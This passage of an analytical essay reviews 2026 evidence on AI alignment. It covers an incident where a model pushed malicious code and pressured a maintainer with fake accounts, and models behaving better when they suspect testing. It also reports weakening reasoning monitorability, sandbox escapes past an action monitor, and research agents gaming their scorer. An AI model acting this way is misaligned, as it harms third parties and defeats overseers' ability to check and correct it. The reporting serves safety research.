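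A second incident that month, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave researchers a chance to study why a model had misbehaved. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with the usual cybersecurity safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that no real-world harm resulted.

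During the exercise, the model had described the maintainer as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulated environment. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

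After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample when it went back to the task, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They suggest that its alignment training may have carried over well to answering questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. If they are right, a repair can fail to carry over from one kind of task to another even within a single model.

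Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually stated that its results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 didn't try, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. So did the reasoning of two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which attacked much less often. A more capable model would get past more of those obstacles. Some failures in 2026 were therefore survivable partly because the models weren't skilled enough to do more harm, which supports Aschenbrenner's third premise.

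### Whether the repairs worked

Anthropic's newer models behave much better in tests. In the simulated exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

Taken at face value, these results are what Leike's approach promises. Developers saw a serious failure, and within months their next models rarely repeated it. But the newer models are much more likely to suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of the simulated exercises. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so 96% of the time in a separate AISI test. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, it may behave differently in ordinary use.

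Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains it. The reasons the newer models give for refusing don't settle the question. The models mostly say that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A well-aligned model would say this, but a model that had guessed the purpose of the test might say it too.

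A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them because it expects no harm, which would lead testers to overestimate how often it would attack real people. Testers will underestimate this if the model holds back because it thinks someone is checking its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real, since Mythos 5 said the same about a real person.

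Anthropic has tried to measure models' awareness of being tested from their internal activity as well as their words. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's behavioral audits, and a judge rates how far that awareness influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that, by this measure, awareness influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic reported little about whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the newer models' good behavior would carry over to ordinary use.

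The problem is a modest, present-day version of MIRI's board game. It doesn't show that the newer models have bad goals, and better training may well explain most of the improvement. But developers need to know whether a repair has worked before they rely on it in the next model, and their tests are becoming less useful for checking. Faster progress would make checking harder. Testers were already struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

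### The decline of visible reasoning

A year after Aschenbrenner predicted that AI systems would stop reasoning in readable English, a large group of researchers gave a similar warning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that reading a model's reasoning was a promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, but that the opportunity might be fragile. The paper asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect whether a model's reasoning could be monitored.

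Visible reasoning is still available, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the Mythos 5 incident without it. In May 2026 Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, wrote in a personal capacity that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad, for example by reading their reasoning. But he thought this might be an easy phase for oversight that would end as capabilities rise.

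By December his assessment was gloomier. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could manage only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unseen could also plan something harmful without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

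Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to. They still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often models do it without being asked.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls its measures imperfect. The better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more reasoning it can do without writing anything down, and some changes in architecture further increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

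Aschenbrenner was therefore right about the direction, though the change is more gradual than he described. The decline has begun before any intelligence explosion, and much of it comes from ordinary improvements in training. An explosion would quickly produce many such improvements, along with new architectures, so it would probably speed up the decline.

Developers can also monitor a model's actions, and AISI tested how well this works. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes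 that needed the most complicated actions.

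## Using AI for alignment research, and slowing down to gain time

If AI systems work much faster than the people overseeing them, developers could give the alignment research to AI too. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on this, although his fourth premise is that the AI systems doing it may be untrustworthy or too slow. In either case, developers could gain time only by slowing the capabilities work.

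### Aligning one generation at a time

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer has defended the hopeful version of the plan, in which each system aligns a slightly better successor. People would align only the first system, which would be close enough to human experts in ability that they could judge most of its work.

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that people should try extremely hard to use AI labor for alignment research, but most of his essay is about how the attempt could fail. A system might sabotage the research, or do honest work that nobody can evaluate. He is more hopeful about experimental research, where people can check results, than about conceptual research, where they mostly have to judge arguments.

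Both failures are harder to catch because there are few trusted measurements of alignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, points out that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. So passing such tests is weak evidence that an AI is safe to use as a researcher.

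Pistillo and colleagues call the spread of flaws from one generation of AI to the next a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned AI researcher could tamper with the next model's training data or reward signal, or sabotage the tests that would expose the problem. If it wanted its successor to share its goals, it would face an alignment problem too, which might be as hard for it as for people. But it could do plenty of damage just by failing to stop a bad successor.

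Small risks add up over generations of AI systems. Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold improvement consists of five tenfold steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of an undetected serious flaw, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. At 1% per step, it would be about 5%. The real risks may not be independent, since a good successor might discover an earlier mistake and a bad one might hide it, but the calculation still shows why Aschenbrenner wants very high confidence before every step.

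### What AI agents have achieved in alignment research

In the best-known experiments, a small AI model stands in for the human supervisor. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, among them Aschenbrenner, used a GPT-2-level model to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistaken ones. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, an effect the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization. On typical language tasks, it recovered about half of the gap between the small model's performance and what GPT-4 achieved when trained on correct answers. It recovered much less on the kind of data that companies use to train chatbots, in which people compare two answers.

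In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The score was the share of the gap recovered. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% with only the weak teacher's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75. The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student about 4 billion, small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

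Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chatbot comparisons, and their best score was 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Each agent had its own isolated environment, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

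The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting answers that happened to suit that test. People also gave each agent a different rough direction to start from. Without this, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly.

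The results carried over unevenly to other settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on programming. They also used Anthropic's production training system to train Claude Sonnet 4 with a method that had earlier scored 0.78. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they had not drawn out enough of the large model's knowledge, so this failure may be fixable. But Aschenbrenner's plan needs methods that carry over to much larger and stranger systems.

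The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They had no access to the correct test labels, so they worked some out by changing a single answer, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score went up. On the programming problems, they bypassed the weak teacher by running the code to see whether it worked. The researchers patched the environment, and the agents found new tricks. An agent doesn't need a hidden plan against people to produce alignment results that look much better than they are, because pursuing its score can be enough. This happened even on a problem that Wen and colleagues had chosen because success on it is easy to measure.

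Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up is more encouraging. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and preserved the model's capabilities. It also worked in a separate audit that used long conversations, and on a model 4.5 times larger. So AI agents can already do useful alignment research on failures that people have identified and can test for, but Aschenbrenner worries mostly about failures that nobody has seen yet.

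### How much of AI research companies have handed over

AI companies are gradually transferring AI research to AI agents before these doubts are settled. Pistillo and colleagues call this transfer a handoff, and they trace it through doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions.

Most of the work has already moved to AI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the public a more direct measure. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Pistillo and colleagues put the starting point at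 under 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously on any part of the research the company measured.

People review very little of what the agents do. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two of every thousand transcripts, and people read about 50 of those flagged. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues' summary gives the share as "less than 0.01%", but by their own calculation it is at least a hundred times smaller than that. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

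Having people read only a tiny share of transcripts isn't necessarily dangerous, because most are routine and reading more of them at random would catch little. Anthropic also screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August, this screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Safety depends mainly on whether the monitors pick out the right cases and whether people then recognize what they are looking at. Outside testers have planted bad behavior in transcripts to see what the monitors miss. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers, although US airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their displays.

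Human review can also be slow even when the monitors work. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers handling 50 a week would need almost two years to clear them. Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, but the agents would be working quickly too.

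Decision-making is the part of AI research that has shifted least to AI. The summary of Pistillo and colleagues' report suggests that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, but the evidence in the report is more limited. People still set the broad direction and decide whether to train or release a model, while agents increasingly choose the experiments and are getting better at it. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

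Leaving the final decision to people may achieve little if they approve whatever the AI agents recommend. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favor.

Companies also have a strong reason to remove people from the process. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without those waits, the same session could finish in a fifth of the time. As agents get faster, each remaining human check holds up more work, and a company that keeps its checks will fall behind one that drops them.

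So far, nobody can show that the first AIs doing research are trustworthy. Companies are relying on AI monitors that may share these AIs' blind spots, and on a few people who see almost none of the work.

### Whether alignment research can keep pace

Even if the AIs doing alignment research turn out to be honest, how fast they make progress will depend on how much computing power they get. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to be willing to give alignment a large share during an intelligence explosion. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and 12% of what it used for research done by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capabilities. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures. METR had planned to check the computing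 power devoted to safety during its study of Anthropic, but this was dropped partway through, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

A small share might be enough if alignment experiments stay cheap, and $18,000 is very little for a leading laboratory. Human time could then become the tighter limit. If a tenth of the time alignment research takes today goes to judgments that only people can make, the research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. If it were a fifth, the research could go at most five times as fast. Capabilities research has the same kind of limit, but computers can check more of its results, so companies can probably reduce the human time it needs further.

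Wen and colleagues also think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing tests that agents can't cheat. For now, people have to design these tests, and the agents' unexpected tricks show how difficult that is. But the researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

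Even if AI sped up alignment research as much as capabilities research, each step in capabilities would come with only as much alignment research as it does now. Some evidence also can't be hurried. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of its models' break-ins, and AI researchers can't run experiments on a failure that nobody has noticed.

### Whether companies will slow down

Developers could instead hold capabilities back until alignment research catches up. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make "any costly tradeoffs" for safety, and OpenAI's record at the time supported him. In 2023 OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, that the company had repeatedly turned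 down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to the promised amount.

Aschenbrenner's remark is out of date, at least for OpenAI, which has since made some real sacrifices. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests.

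These pauses were short, though, and a successor to the shelved model came out in November. A company also gives up more by pausing when progress is faster. The September pause lasted eleven days. If progress were ten times faster, a pause that long would give rivals time to make advances that used to take nearly four months, and the company might well have to pause on ambiguous evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own. It now says it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The reasoning is that one laboratory stopping alone would only change who leads. That is plausible when several companies are close together, but if every company uses the same argument, none of them stops. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,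 has since called on developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and check its measurements. Without such checks, no company could know whether the others were keeping an agreement.

### Christiano's case for stopping now

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to stop earlier. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published in November, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Separately, he thought the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within that year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also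 attributes to him a 50% chance of disaster, with no one-year limit, if developers go as fast as they can.

According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, so that they keep the option of slowing down later. A company might notice halfway through an intelligence explosion that its models are becoming dangerous. If China had already stolen them, or could do so at any time, the company could not end the explosion by stopping its own work, and it would feel forced to continue. Good security has to come first because it takes time to build, and the company may not have that time later.

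Christiano thinks that no current approach on its own has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. A pause would make it more likely that people could wait for that solution.

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, also calls for a slowdown agreed between the parties. Its scenario *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing and its misaligned AI eventually takes over. In the other, the company shuts the suspect system down and returns to an older model whose reasoning people can read. It has time to do this partly because the US government has given it most of its American rivals' computing power. The scenario shows how much the project thinks a slowdown would depend on what competitors do, but it isn't evidence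 that a slowdown would work.

The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals will catch up. If the most careful company stops, a less careful one may build superintelligence first, and if American companies stop together, Chinese ones may take the lead. Christiano answers that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. But compliance with his proposal would also be hard to verify, because work on algorithms may need only small experiments, while large training runs need large data centers that outsiders can see. Whether small experiments are enough is also central to the dispute over whether a chip shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion. If they are, an explosion is more likely and a halt to algorithmic research is harder to enforce.

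Other people worry that an early pause would use up support that would be more useful later. The public and governments may tolerate a halt for only so long, and a month's pause after AI has automated research might allow many times as much alignment work as a month's pause now, when people and today's agents would do the research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, therefore proposes a conditional slowdown. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed a set threshold, incentives would push it to move chips and people from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI.

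Waiting for a threshold works only if someone can tell when a company has reached it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text after its initial training. Laboratories would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's own loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

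A limit on loss would have the advantage of slowing the growth of unwritten reasoning, which OpenAI has linked to better text prediction. But loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in later reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still train its models to become much better AI researchers.
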